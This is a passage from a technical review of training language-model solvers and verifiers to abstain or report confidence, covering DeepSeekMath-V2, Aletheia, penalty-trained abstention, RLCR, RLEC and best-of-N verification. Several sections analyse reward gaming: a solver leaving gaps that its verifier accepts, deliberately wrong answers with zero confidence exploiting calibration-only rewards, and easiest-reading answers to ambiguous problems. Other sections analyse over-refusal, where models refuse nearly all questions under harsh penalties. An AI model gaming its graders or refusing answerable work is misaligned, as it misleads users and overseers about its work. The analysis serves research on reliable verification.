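A wrong proof earns a reward of 0 if the solver rates it correct and 0.24 if the solver rates it wrong. A correct proof earns 1 if the solver rates it correct. For any given proof, the reward is highest when the solver's rating matches the verifier's.

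Admitting failure never pays more than trying, however. A solver that submitted an empty proof and rated it 0 would earn 0.24. Suppose it makes a real attempt instead, which is correct with probability p and otherwise fatally flawed. Even if it always rates the attempt 0, it earns on average

0.76p + 0.24(1 − p) = 0.24 + 0.52p.

This is more than 0.24 whenever p is above zero. The reward therefore avoids the "empty solution loop" that Singh and colleagues had to prevent in V1, where a model could earn more reward by writing solutions that were easy to judge. It also avoids a problem with penalizing errors, where a solver stops attempting questions it often gets wrong and so never improves on them.

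The solver learns to describe its failures but not to withhold a proof, so whether to show a doubtful proof to a user remains a separate decision.

### What a self-rating of 1 means

As in V1, the term 1 − |s′ − s| favours extreme ratings, so a solver's rating of its own proof is not a probability of correctness. If a proof is correct with probability p and otherwise fatally flawed, the best rating is 1 when p is above one half and 0 when it is below.

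The cut-off of one half matches a penalty of λ = 1. Changing the weight of 0.24 would not change the cut-off, because the weight multiplies the reward for every rating equally. The middle score of 0.5 doesn't change it either, since the solver should still rate a proof 1 only when the verifier is more likely than not to give it 1. A user who wants a threshold of 0.75 would need a reward that elicits probabilities, like the logarithmic one Garg and colleagues use.

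The grade m can push the cut-off below one half, because a rating of 0 earns its full reward only if the solver also identifies a real fault. Suppose that when a proof is wrong, the solver finds the fault with probability q. Apart from the common factor of 0.24, rating the proof 0 earns q(1 − p) on average, while rating it 1 earns p. Calling it correct then pays more if

p > q/(1 + q).

With q = 0.5, the cut-off is one third. A solver that suspects an error but often cannot locate it does better to call the proof correct, even when the proof is probably wrong. The prompt's instructions have a similar effect, because they tie a score of 1 to finding no faults and don't mention how confident the solver should be. This is a drawback for abstention, because a vague doubt can be a good reason to decline.

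The solver also learns to agree with the verifier, whose scores replace a mathematician's during this stage. If the verifier consistently accepts a certain kind of gap, the solver can leave that gap in its proof, rate the proof 1, and still get the full reward.

### How one verifier labels proofs for the next

In each round, Shao and colleagues train the verifier first. They then initialize the solver with the verifier's weights and train it to write proofs. From the second round onwards, the verifier starts from a model fine-tuned on selected outputs of the previous round, so that it can both grade and write proofs. V1 trains both roles in every step.

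As the solver improves, its errors become harder to spot, and the verifier may miss them in a single reading. These proofs are useful for training the next verifier, but someone has to label them. Mathematicians did this at first, with several of the verifier's analyses as a guide. Shao and colleagues then automated the procedure:

1. The verifier writes n separate analyses of a proof.
2. The system submits every analysis that reports a fault to m rounds of meta-verification, and the analysis counts as valid if a majority confirm it.
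3. If at least k of the analyses with the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score. If no reported fault holds up, it gets 1. The system discards all other proofs or sends them to mathematicians.

For example, suppose three of eight analyses give a proof 0, the other five give it 1, and k = 2. If meta-verification confirms two of the three objections, the label is 0. If it confirms none, the label is 1. If it confirms only one, the proof gets no automatic label.

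The procedure relies on the fact that confirming a reported error is easier than finding one. Only a few of many readings may notice the division by zero in step 7, but once an analysis points to it, the meta-verifier needs to check only that step. In the last two rounds, the automatic labels replaced human ones entirely. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with mathematicians' judgments in quality checks, but they don't give an agreement rate.

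Meta-verification can remove invented faults from the labels, but it cannot catch faults that every analysis missed. A proof with such a fault gets the label 1, which trains the next verifier to accept such proofs. Running more analyses helps only if the verifier has some chance of noticing the fault.

Kong and colleagues used human labels to train their own verifier from a model with 35 billion parameters. Most of their roughly 2,000 expert annotations were of flawed proofs, the same imbalance that made Mirror-Critique's verifier reject everything. To address this, they had models repair flawed proofs by following the experts' corrections, and other strong models checked the repairs. This added about 1,200 valid proofs to the training data.

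### Choosing among 32 proofs

On hard problems, the solver often finds faults in its proof but cannot fix them within the 128,000-token limit. Shao and colleagues therefore give the proof and the self-analysis back to the solver and ask for a revision. They repeat this until the solver rates its proof 1 or has made eight attempts.

DeepSeekMath-V2 was tested on the 31 problems of the 2024 shortlist for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), with 32 independent series of attempts per problem. The average quality of the final proofs rose substantially with more attempts per series. Choosing the proof with the highest self-rating also gave clearly better results than the average of the 32, which is what a random choice would be expected to achieve. The self-rating therefore worked for choosing among proofs, where voting was impossible.

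However, the system's own verifier graded the proofs in this experiment, by majority vote over 32 analyses of each proof. The solver had been trained to predict that verifier's scores, so the result shows that it predicts them well on new problems. The experiment did not measure how well the solver's choices agree with a mathematician's.

The same problem affects a comparison on 91 in-house problems at the level of the Chinese high-school league. DeepSeekMath-V2 scored higher than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five branches of mathematics tested, but its own verifier again graded the proofs, and only DeepSeekMath-V2 had been trained to score well with it.

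*Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (NVIDIA, 2025) suggests that such a grader could mislead by rewarding style or correct procedure instead of mathematical validity. In that study, reinforcement learning improved the verifiers' results on proofs but did not make them more precise at selecting solutions with correct final answers. The paper takes this as a sign that current models often make this mistake.

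### Passing 64 checks

For the hardest problems, the system searches much longer. It starts with 64 proofs and writes 64 analyses of each. It then takes the 64 proofs with the highest average scores and pairs each with eight analyses, preferring those that report faults. It writes one revised proof from each of these 512 pairs. The search ends when a proof passes all 64 checks, or after 16 iterations. By then, the system may have written more than 8,000 proofs of one theorem.

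Mathematicians graded the highest-scoring proof for each problem from three competitions:

| Competition | Problems | Solved completely | Share of points |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 6 | 5 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad (CMO) 2024 | 6 | 4 | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 | 12 | 11 | 98.3% |

The first two results are at gold-medal level. On the Putnam, a competition for North American undergraduates, the system scored 118 of 120 points, while the best human contestant scored 90. These results are much better evidence that the proofs are correct than the verifier's grades are, although DeepSeek arranged the competition grading itself.

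The stopping rule could also serve as an abstention rule, if the system returned only proofs that pass all 64 checks. Shao and colleagues write that every completely solved problem had a proof that passed them all, and that the solver "typically" identified the genuine faults in its other proofs. If none of the four imperfect proofs passed, this rule would have answered 20 of the 24 problems without an error. Even so, the true selective risk could be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. Shao and colleagues did not test an abstention policy or report coverage or selective risk, and the system submitted its best proof whether or not it had passed.

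For a single proof, passing 64 checks shows with 95% confidence that the verifier would reject it in less than about 4.6% of readings. It doesn't give the probability that the proof is correct, because a proof whose flaw the verifier never notices passes every time. If the verifier notices the flaw in 5% of readings, the proof passes 64 independent checks with probability 0.95⁶⁴, or about 4%. If the search produces 100 such proofs, the chance that at least one passes is about 98%. As with Garg and colleagues' repeated attempts, a longer search needs a stricter test for the same reliability.

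The rule can also reject many valid proofs. If the verifier wrongly objects to a valid proof in only 1% of readings, the proof fails the test 47% of the time. Kong and colleagues use a milder version, in which their verifier accepts a proof only if it passes all eight checks.

### Aletheia returns nothing when its attempts run out

*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes Aletheia, a Google DeepMind research system that can stop without a solution. A generator (the solver) proposes a solution, a verifier judges it and a reviser corrects it. The system repeats these steps until the verifier approves a solution or it reaches a preset limit on attempts. All three parts use the same general model, an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think.

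Feng and colleagues separated the verifier for much the same reason that Shao and colleagues changed their reward. The model found more flaws when it read a finished solution without the reasoning that produced it. This may be because training encourages the model to guess or bluff, or because a long chain of reasoning makes a wrong solution seem better supported than it is.

The share of problems Aletheia answers, and the accuracy of its answers, depend heavily on the test:

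| Test | Problems | Solutions returned | Correct among those returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMO-ProofBench Advanced (olympiad level) | 30 | 29 | over 95% |
| FutureMath Basic (doctoral exercises) | internal set | under 60% | over 82% |
| FirstProof, run A (research lemmas) | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| FirstProof, run B (research lemmas) | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| Open Erdős problems | 700 | 212 | 63 of 200 graded |

On the doctoral exercises, the selective risk was below 18%, so returning these solutions scores better than refusing everything at any penalty up to about 4.5. On the Erdős problems, experts found 137 of the 200 solutions (68.5%) fundamentally flawed, so returning them scores better than refusing everything only at penalties below 0.46.

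The Erdős run took place in December 2025 with a weaker model. Its problems were listed as open in a database of the mathematician Paul Erdős's questions, so a correct solution to any given one was unlikely. If Aletheia had no correct solution to any of the 488 problems on which it returned nothing, then it declined 488 of the 625 problems for which it lacked a correct solution, or 78%. It still returned more than two flawed solutions for every correct one.

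Of the 63 correct solutions, 13 (6.5% of all graded solutions) answered the question Erdős intended. The other 50 answered a different version, often one with a trivial answer. Feng and colleagues report that the model tends to choose the easiest reading of an ambiguous question. A verifier that accepts the same reading cannot catch this, as in the earlier example of an ambiguous word problem.

*Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) shows individual refusals in more detail. FirstProof consists of ten problems from mathematicians' current research whose solutions they had not yet published. The team ran Aletheia twice, with a different base model each time, and both runs returned solutions to the same six problems. On the other four, the runs either reported "No solution found" or produced nothing within the time limit, so the coverage figure combines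 refusals with attempts that ran out of time.

In the headline result, Aletheia solved all six problems it answered, but this counts the better of two runs for each problem, which Feng and colleagues chose using their own expertise. Run A alone had a selective risk of 33%, because one proof had a critical flaw and another lacked adequate detail. Run B's was 17%, because it misread a question. One of run B's successes is also in doubt, since only five of seven experts accepted the proof.

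One abstention in run B came from an extra check after Aletheia had finished. Gemini 3 Deep Think, prompted to review each solution as a journal referee would, rejected a solution that Aletheia had submitted. In run A, it rated the critically flawed proof as fixable and revised it, but the flaw remained.

Feng and colleagues made this self-filtering a central aim of the design. They suspect that many mathematicians would accept fewer solutions in return for more reliable ones, because experts have limited time to check proofs. Mathematicians can't make that trade directly by lowering Aletheia's limit on attempts, because a lower limit would reduce coverage without making the verifier stricter about the solutions it approves.

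## Penalising wrong answers while the solver is trained

In the systems described so far, a verifier's score or a limit on attempts determines when to refuse. A solver can also be trained to make this decision itself. During training, it is allowed to write "I don't know" instead of an answer, and it loses λ points for each wrong answer. The trained solver needs only one response per question and no separate verifier.

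Ideally, the solver would learn to answer exactly those questions it has at least a λ/(1 + λ) chance of getting right. Training can instead lead it to answer everything or refuse everything. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, use the solver's accuracy before training to predict which of the two will happen.

### The break-even penalty

Bottman and Oblomkov trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K. A correct answer earned 1, "I don't know" earned 0, and a wrong or unreadable answer earned −λ. Before this training, the model abstained on 2% of problems. When it answered, it was right 70.1% of the time, measured with eight samples on each of 2,000 training problems.

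If the average accuracy is p, an answer earns on average

g = p − λ(1 − p),

which is zero at the break-even penalty λ* = p/(1 − p). Here that is 0.701/0.299, or 2.34.

Bottman and Oblomkov used the variant of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation. If k of the n responses in a group abstain, each answer gets an average advantage of (k/n)g and each abstention gets an average of −((n − k)/n)g. At λ = 9.38, g is −2.10, so in a group of eight responses with two abstentions, each answer gets an average of −0.53 and each abstention +1.58. Training on groups that contain both answers and abstentions therefore pushes the model towards answering when λ is below λ* and towards abstaining when it is above. If the accuracy stayed at 0.701, the model should end up answering every question in the first case and none in the second.

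Bottman and Oblomkov trained six copies for 100 steps each and tested them on 500 held-out problems.

| Penalty | Value of λ | Accuracy at which answering pays | Runs | Share of problems refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ*/4 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 2 | 1% and 3% |
| 0.8λ* | 1.88 | 0.65 | 1 | 3% |
| 1.25λ* | 2.93 | 0.75 | 1 | 6% |
| 4λ* | 9.38 | 0.90 | 2 | 99% or more in both |

At 4λ*, the models declined to answer even the problems that the untrained model had solved in all eight samples. Answers disappeared from the training samples between steps 40 and 80. When all eight responses to a problem are abstentions, GRPO makes no update for that problem, so training doesn't move the model back towards answering it.

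These results come from six runs of one small model, and two of the four penalties had only one run each. Six other settings with logic puzzles and code also support the prediction. In those settings, the safe option is an unproved claim instead of "I don't know", and again no run that started on the favourable side of break-even ended in collapse.

### Why one run above break-even kept answering

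The run at 1.25λ* answered 94% of the problems, even though its penalty was above break-even and the simple prediction was that it would drift towards refusing everything.

At the model's initial accuracy of 0.701, an answer lost 0.18 points on average at this penalty. Within 40 steps, its accuracy on the training problems it answered had passed 0.75, and answers began to gain points on average. At an accuracy of 0.79, the average gain is 0.17 points. Accuracy also rose in the two runs at 4λ*, to 0.80 and 0.77, but at that penalty it must exceed 0.90 for answers to gain points on average.

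The rise in accuracy among answered problems is unlikely to be mainly the result of models declining the hard ones. In the two runs at λ*/4, the models hardly ever abstained, yet their accuracy rose from 0.71 to 0.79 in one run and from 0.73 to 0.79 in the other.

Bottman and Oblomkov call this a race. When the penalty is above break-even, the solver starts to abstain more often, while practice makes its remaining answers more accurate. The solver recovers if its accuracy passes λ/(1 + λ) while it still answers often. If it stops answering before then, it can no longer improve through practice.

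They tested this explanation on logic puzzles, in which a 3-billion-parameter model decides whether a statement follows from given rules. When it does not follow, the model can falsely claim that it does, for a small, certain reward. It can also try to demonstrate that it does not, which earns more if a program accepts the demonstration. In a control condition, demonstrations were rewarded at random, with a probability equal to the share of the untrained model's demonstrations that were valid. This kept the average reward the same at the start of training, but better demonstrations no longer earned more.

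Bottman and Oblomkov compared nine pairs of runs that started on the unfavourable side of break-even. With real checking, five of the nine models were still mostly attempting demonstrations at the end, two were in between and two had collapsed. With random rewards, all nine collapsed. This is good evidence that runs avoid collapse because the model improves, although abstention had no such control.

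The race also suggests starting with a mild penalty and raising it once the solver is accurate enough. On the harder logic puzzles, three models trained under an unfavourable reward from the start made the honest attempt on only 20% to 47% of the relevant puzzles after 160 steps. Three that were first trained under more favourable rewards ended at 78% to 82%. Nobody has shown that such a schedule works for abstention. Even if it did, the mild penalty would keep the solver answering without teaching it which questions to refuse.

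### An average decides for every question

The break-even point depends on the solver's average accuracy, but whether it should refuse a question depends on its accuracy on that question. Suppose a solver is right 95% of the time on half of its questions and 45% of the time on the other half, for an average accuracy of 70%.

| Average reward | λ = 2 | λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Answering an easy question | +0.85 | +0.80 |
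| Answering a hard question | −0.65 | −1.20 |
| Answering everything | +0.10 | −0.20 |
| Answering the easy half and refusing the rest | +0.43 | +0.40 |

At both penalties the best policy is to answer the easy questions and abstain on the hard ones. But an update made on one question also changes the solver's behaviour on others. If each update changed the tendency to abstain by the same amount on every question, the solver could only learn whichever choice scored better on average, which would be to answer everything at λ = 2 and nothing at λ = 3.

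The GSM8K runs came close to this. At penalties below λ*, the models still answered most of the problems on which the untrained model's accuracy was too low to justify an answer. At 4λ*, they refused problems that the untrained model had always solved. The run at 1.25λ* did distinguish slightly between harder and easier problems, refusing 11% of those that the untrained model had solved in at most five of eight samples and 1% of the others. Some of the harder problems may have become easy enough during training to be worth answering, so answering them was not necessarily a mistake.

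In the logic and code settings, Bottman and Oblomkov measured how much an update on one kind of question affected the model's choice on another. Before training, the update changed the choice on the other kind almost as much as on its own. They did not measure this for abstention, but a similar spillover would explain why the GSM8K models refused to answer nearly all questions or almost none.

A threshold on a verifier's score avoids this difficulty because code applies it to each question separately. The runs are therefore a reason to keep the threshold outside the solver, at least for a small model trained with a single penalty.

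The race may also explain an earlier result. In the logic-puzzle experiments of *Honesty over Accuracy*, heavy abstention was temporary under one penalty and permanent under a harsher one, as Bottman and Oblomkov's account predicts.

### Rewarding an accurate statement of confidence

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to always give an answer, examine its uncertainty and then state a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward in this method, RLCR, is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between q and that 1 or 0. A correct answer therefore receives 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one receives −q².

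If the answer is correct with probability p, the expected reward is

p(1 − (1 − q)²) − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)².

The term (q − p)² is zero only when q = p, so the solver does best to state its true probability of being right. Its expected reward is then p², which grows with p, so the solver also does best to give the answer most likely to be correct. For example, with p = 0.7, stating 0.7 earns 0.49 on average, while stating 1 earns 0.40 and stating 0.5 earns 0.45. The reward therefore encourages both accuracy and calibration, without requiring a choice of λ before training. DeepSeekMath-V2's self-assessment reward uses the absolute difference instead of the squared difference, so it favours ratings of 0 or 1.

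The reward for correctness is essential. With the squared error alone, a solver whose answer is correct with probability p could expect a reward of at most −p(1 − p), but it could get 0 by deliberately writing a wrong answer and stating a confidence of 0. Damani and colleagues point out that earlier methods, which rewarded only calibration, could be exploited in this way.

Replacing the squared penalty with a logarithmic one brings the problem back. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, reported with 50% confidence, would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer reported with zero confidence would earn 0. Garg and colleagues can safely use a logarithmic reward because training their verifier cannot change the solutions it rates.

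RLCR weakens the incentive to get hard questions right, because a correct answer adds less reward when the solver's confidence is low. At confidence q, a correct answer earns 2q more points than a wrong one, which is 1.8 points at a confidence of 0.9 but only 0.2 at 0.1. The solver still attempts hard questions, and its confidence can rise as it improves.

### Stated confidence against a separate classifier

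Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B in two separate experiments, one on 15,000 mathematics problems and the other on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. The HotpotQA questions require the model to combine facts from two paragraphs mixed with irrelevant ones. For two thirds of these questions, they removed one or both of the needed paragraphs.

They compared RLCR with ordinary reinforcement learning and with a second 7-billion-parameter model, here called a verifier, trained to predict whether the ordinary solver's answers were right. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy after answers are sorted into ten confidence bands. Ranking is the chance that a random correct answer has a higher confidence than a random wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

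| Training data and method | Accuracy | Calibration error | Ranking | Ranking on other kinds of task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, ordinary RL | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA, ordinary RL with classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| HotpotQA, RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Mathematics, ordinary RL | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics, ordinary RL with classifier | 72.9% | 0.10 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
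| Mathematics, RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Mathematics, RLCR after a warm-up | 72.2% | 0.08 | 0.78 | 0.66 |

RLCR made the solver's stated confidence far more accurate, with almost no loss of correct answers. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the solver's confidence was useless for deciding which answers to withhold.

In mathematics, however, the separate classifier ranked answers much better than plain RLCR (0.78 against 0.67), with the same calibration error. RLCR matched it only after a warm-up in which the model imitated 500 examples containing uncertainty analyses by the stronger DeepSeek-R1. This warm-up also lowered accuracy on other kinds of task from 50.9% to 43.8%. For a system that solves problems like those in its training data, these results give no reason to prefer the solver's own confidence to a verifier, except that it avoids running a second model.

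On unfamiliar tasks, the HotpotQA solver's confidence had a calibration error of 0.21, compared with 0.46 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.24 with the classifier. An error of 0.21 is still too large to rely on a threshold chosen from a penalty. Someone who set τ = 0.75 could easily receive answers that are right much less than 75% of the time.

Stated confidence can also help to choose among samples. On average over seven datasets, weighting each vote by its stated confidence gave higher accuracy than either majority voting or taking the single most confident answer. However, on unfamiliar tasks, the confidences for different answers to the same question often added up to more than 1, even though only one of those answers can be right.

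### Stating the threshold in the question

RLCR needs a rule outside the model to turn a confidence into a refusal. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* presents RLEC, in which the user writes the threshold τ into the prompt and the model itself answers or abstains. As with the open rubrics of Kalai and colleagues, one model is meant to serve every user, but in RLEC the model is trained to follow the stated threshold.

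The RLCR and RLEC rewards are closely related. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 − τ, a wrong one earns −τ, and an RLCR model answers whenever q is at least the threshold τ. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, a correct answer earns q − q²/2 and a wrong one earns −q²/2, which is half the RLCR reward in each case. RLCR therefore scores q across all thresholds at once, while RLEC draws one threshold at random for each training question and rewards the decision made at that threshold.

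An earlier attempt at this, Explicit Risk Thresholding, produced models that abstained equally often at every threshold. It set λ = τ/(1 − τ), as the theory requires, but trained with standard GRPO, which divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a group of eight responses with two wrong answers and six abstentions, each wrong answer earns −1 at τ = 0.5 and −9 at τ = 0.9. After the division, each wrong answer has an advantage of −1.73 and each abstention +0.58 in both cases, so the larger penalty has no effect.

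Only groups that contain all three of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions preserve some of this difference, and these groups were rare. RLEC keeps the difference by subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, so the wrong answers have advantages of −0.75 at τ = 0.5 and −6.75 at τ = 0.9.

This creates a second problem because the penalty grows without limit as τ approaches 1, so questions with high thresholds can dominate the updates. RLEC multiplies all three rewards by (1 − τ)ᵇ, which does not change when answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining. The exponent b rises from 0 to 1 during training, so training starts with the full penalties and later reduces them. The model never learned to tell the thresholds apart with b fixed at 1, while with b fixed at 0 it learned early but its abstention rate fluctuated sharply.

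The experiments used Qwen3 models with 4 and 30 billion parameters, trained on equal numbers of mathematics and HotpotQA questions with thresholds up to 0.9. As the threshold τ rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the 4B model's abstention rate on eight benchmarks rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. The model responds to the threshold, but its accuracy at τ = 0.9 is still well short of the 90% target.

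The penalty at τ = 0.9 is 9, almost the same as the 9.38 that made Bottman and Oblomkov's models refuse everything. RLEC probably avoids this partly because it mixes thresholds, and questions with low thresholds keep the model answering and improving. Its model is also larger and its tasks differ, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

RLEC also refused selectively. On problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, raising the threshold from a low value removed many wrong answers but barely changed the share of correct ones. A solver can therefore still learn to refuse question by question despite spillover between questions.

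### Risk and coverage at 30 billion parameters

The most useful comparison is between RLEC and RLCR at the same coverage. An outside rule withheld the 30B RLCR model's answers when their stated confidence was below τ. The two risk-coverage curves were similar. RLEC had slightly lower risk when the questions from all eight benchmarks were pooled, but RLCR did when each benchmark counted equally. Neither method was clearly better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

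RLEC reached lower coverage than RLCR, which is an advantage for users who want very few errors. The RLCR model put more of its answers in the highest confidence band, and no threshold can separate answers with the same confidence. The confidences it gave were also all multiples of 0.1, whereas RLEC's behaviour changed when τ moved by a few hundredths.

At each of ten thresholds τ, a correct answer scored 1 − τ and a wrong one −τ. Averaged over these thresholds on the pooled questions, RLEC scored 0.261 and RLCR 0.236 at 30B, but RLCR led by 0.235 to 0.214 at 4B. The 30B curves nearly coincide, so most of RLEC's lead there probably comes from stopping at a better point on the curve. Adjusting RLCR's threshold on labelled questions might reduce that lead.

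Both methods failed on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of questions about obscure facts. When forced to answer, the 30B RLEC model was right 8.3% of the time, so it should have refused nearly everything at most thresholds. Its average score was −0.132 and RLCR's was −0.311, both worse than the 0 that refusing every question would have scored. Training on mathematics and on questions with supporting text did not teach either model to recognise facts it had never learned.

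### Refusing questions that have no answer

Recognising that a question is defective is a different skill from recognising that one cannot solve it, though a test may not distinguish them. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on a mixture of sound questions and questions with missing or contradictory information. On a defective question, "I don't know" scored 0.3, and a correct explanation of what was missing added 0.7. The refusal rate on defective questions rose from 9.4% to 68.1%, while false refusals of sound questions rose only from 18.8% to 20.4%. On a sound question, however, a correct answer scored 1, a wrong one 0 and "I don't know" −1. A solver that recognises a question as sound but has only a 1% chance of solving it still gets a higher reward on average by guessing, so this scheme teaches it to detect defects but discourages it from admitting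 its own limits. When trained without the −1 penalty, the model refused 82.4% of defective questions but also 36.2% of sound ones, and its accuracy on sound questions fell from 57.2% to 46.1%. The HotpotQA results for RLCR and RLEC may also mix the two skills, since a model can lower its confidence there by noticing that a paragraph is missing, without any sense of how well it reasons.

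## Solvers and verifiers that were not trained together

A developer can build a system without any training by having one existing model check another's solutions. Researchers can use such pairs to measure how much a verifier's errors hurt performance, because they can change the verifier while keeping the solver fixed. These pairs are also a baseline for joint training, which is worth its expense only if it beats using a verifier that anyone can download or rent.

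### Sampling until something passes

Suppose each of the solver's N solutions is correct with probability p. The verifier accepts a correct solution with probability r and a wrong one with probability f, its false-acceptance rate. The system returns the first solution the verifier accepts and abstains if the verifier accepts none.

A single solution can pass by being correct and accepted or by being wrong and accepted, so it passes with probability

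s = pr + (1 − p)f.

If the solutions and verdicts are independent, all N solutions fail with probability (1 − s)ᴺ. The system therefore returns an answer with probability

1 − (1 − s)ᴺ,

and the first accepted solution, whichever one it is, is correct with probability

pr/s = pr/(pr + (1 − p)f).

This last formula is the earlier odds formula written as a probability. It does not contain N, so for a given question, drawing more samples makes the system more likely to answer but does not make its answer more likely to be correct. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves the same result for a system that picks at random among all the accepted solutions. Stopping at the first accepted solution is just as accurate and uses less of the budget, saving 5% to 25% in Iyengar's simulations on the CodeContests programming problems.

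With p = 0.5, r = 0.9 and f = 0.05, an accepted solution is correct 95% of the time. If the solver can never solve the question, p = 0 and every accepted solution is wrong. A false answer then appears with probability

1 − (1 − f)ᴺ.

If a verifier accepts each incorrect sample independently with probability f = 0.05, the chance that it accepts at least one is 5% for one incorrect sample, 56% for 16 and 96% for 64. Keeping that chance at 5% with 64 incorrect samples would require a false-acceptance rate of about 0.08%.

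Questions that a solver almost never gets right are common. In Iyengar's example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves problems from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard for it, pass@10 would be 96%. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

The next table applies the formulas to a hypothetical test of 100 questions, with r = 0.9 and f = 0.05. The solver is right half the time on 60 of the questions and never right on the other 40.

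| Samples | Right | Wrong | Abstentions | Selective risk | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.0 | 3.5 | 69.5 | 11% | 23.5 | 16.5 |
| 4 | 52.5 | 10.3 | 37.1 | 16% | 42.2 | 21.5 |
| 16 | 56.8 | 25.6 | 17.6 | 31% | 31.3 | −19.8 |
| 64 | 56.8 | 41.7 | 1.5 | 42% | 15.2 | −68.1 |

Accuracy never falls as the number of samples grows, so a developer who tracks only accuracy has no reason to stop adding samples. The score peaks at five samples when λ = 1 and at three when λ = 3. Beyond those peaks, most of the additional answers are wrong answers to questions the solver cannot solve. For the same reason, an error rate certified for single solutions does not hold for the best of N.

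The other kind of error, rejecting correct solutions, does the most harm when there are few samples. Iyengar analysed attempts by a software agent to fix reported bugs, with a language model as the verifier. With one attempt per bug, filtering at a threshold of 0.5 lowered the share of bugs fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%, because there was no other attempt to use when the verifier rejected a correct fix. Iyengar also presents a planning method that estimates r and f from a small labelled sample. The selected setup was no verifier for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two and a stricter one for four or more. But the method counts an abstention as a failure, so a user who wants to avoid wrong fixes might want the filter even for a single attempt.

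### When repeated checks make the same mistake

The formulas assume that, for a given question, each solution's correctness and verdict are independent of those of the other solutions. But real samples often share a wrong answer. In the extreme case where all N solutions are identical and the verifier gives them all the same verdict, the chance of a false answer stays at f however large N is. The 56% and 96% above therefore apply only when wrong solutions differ enough for the verifier to err on each one independently.

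Independence also matters when a system checks one solution several times and takes the majority verdict, because repetition reduces random errors but reinforces systematic ones. Suppose a verifier accepts 30% of wrong solutions. If every wrong solution has the same 30% chance of passing each independent check, a majority of nine checks accepts only 10% of them. If instead 40% of the wrong solutions are persuasive and pass each check with probability 0.75, while the others never pass, a single check still accepts 30%, but a majority of nine accepts 38%.

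Nine checks also accept more of the correct solutions if most checks recognise them. Iyengar proves that, with many samples, extra checks make the returned answers less reliable exactly when they increase f by a larger factor than r.

To see which case applies in practice, Iyengar used published verdicts by eight language models on solutions from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Each check was the verdict of one of these eight judges, chosen at random. On MATH-500, going from one check to nine raised the acceptance of wrong solutions from 50.7% to 53.4% and of correct ones from 93.1% to 95.5%. Accuracy changed by at most 0.3 percentage points. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so consulting more judges could not help much.

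On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the extra checks did help. The judges accepted a quarter fewer wrong solutions, and accuracy rose by 3.3 points with 16 samples and 4.8 points with 64. The benefit of repeated checks therefore has to be measured on questions like those the system will face. Average error rates are not enough, because the judges' accuracy varied with question difficulty. A forecast based on the averages predicted a gain of 7.3 points with 16 samples, more than twice the actual gain.

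Replacing the solver also changes f, because a stronger solver's remaining mistakes are harder to catch. Iyengar used a more thorough set of tests to identify wrong programs by 17 models that pass the standard tests of the HumanEval benchmark. The standard tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31% of those by the much stronger GPT-4o.

For verifiers that give a score, changing the threshold can correct this. At a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models accepted more wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model than from an 8-billion-parameter one. When Iyengar set a separate threshold for each solver, so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 still accepted more wrong answers from the larger model. A developer who upgrades the solver should therefore reset the threshold.

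### Flipping a verifier's verdicts

Few experiments can vary a verifier's quality while keeping everything else the same. Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, did this by reversing a random share of the verdicts from a program that compares answers with the reference. The solver, a one-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, wrote 32 solutions to each of 512 GSM8K questions, and all the selection rules used these same solutions.

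| Selection rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One solution at random | 20.9% |
| Majority vote | 45.5% |
| Perfect verifier | 77.2% |
| Verifier with 10% of verdicts flipped | 53.1% |
| Verifier with 30% flipped | 28.7% |
| Verifier with 50% flipped | 21.1% |
| Verifier that checks only the format | 21.3% |

A verifier that judges 90% of solutions correctly does 24 points worse than a perfect one but still beats the vote. A verifier that judges 70% correctly does much worse than the vote.

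The acceptance formula shows why a few verifier errors do so much harm. With 10% of verdicts flipped, r = 0.9 and f = 0.1. If every question had the average p of 0.209, an accepted solution would be correct 70% of the time. But on a question where only one of the 32 solutions is correct, that falls to 22.5%, because the verifier accepts about three of the 31 wrong solutions on average and has a 90% chance of accepting the correct one.

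On about 117 of the questions, none of the solutions was correct. A system that abstained only when the verifier rejected every solution would rarely abstain on these, since the chance that at least one of 32 wrong solutions passes is 1 − 0.9³², or 97%.

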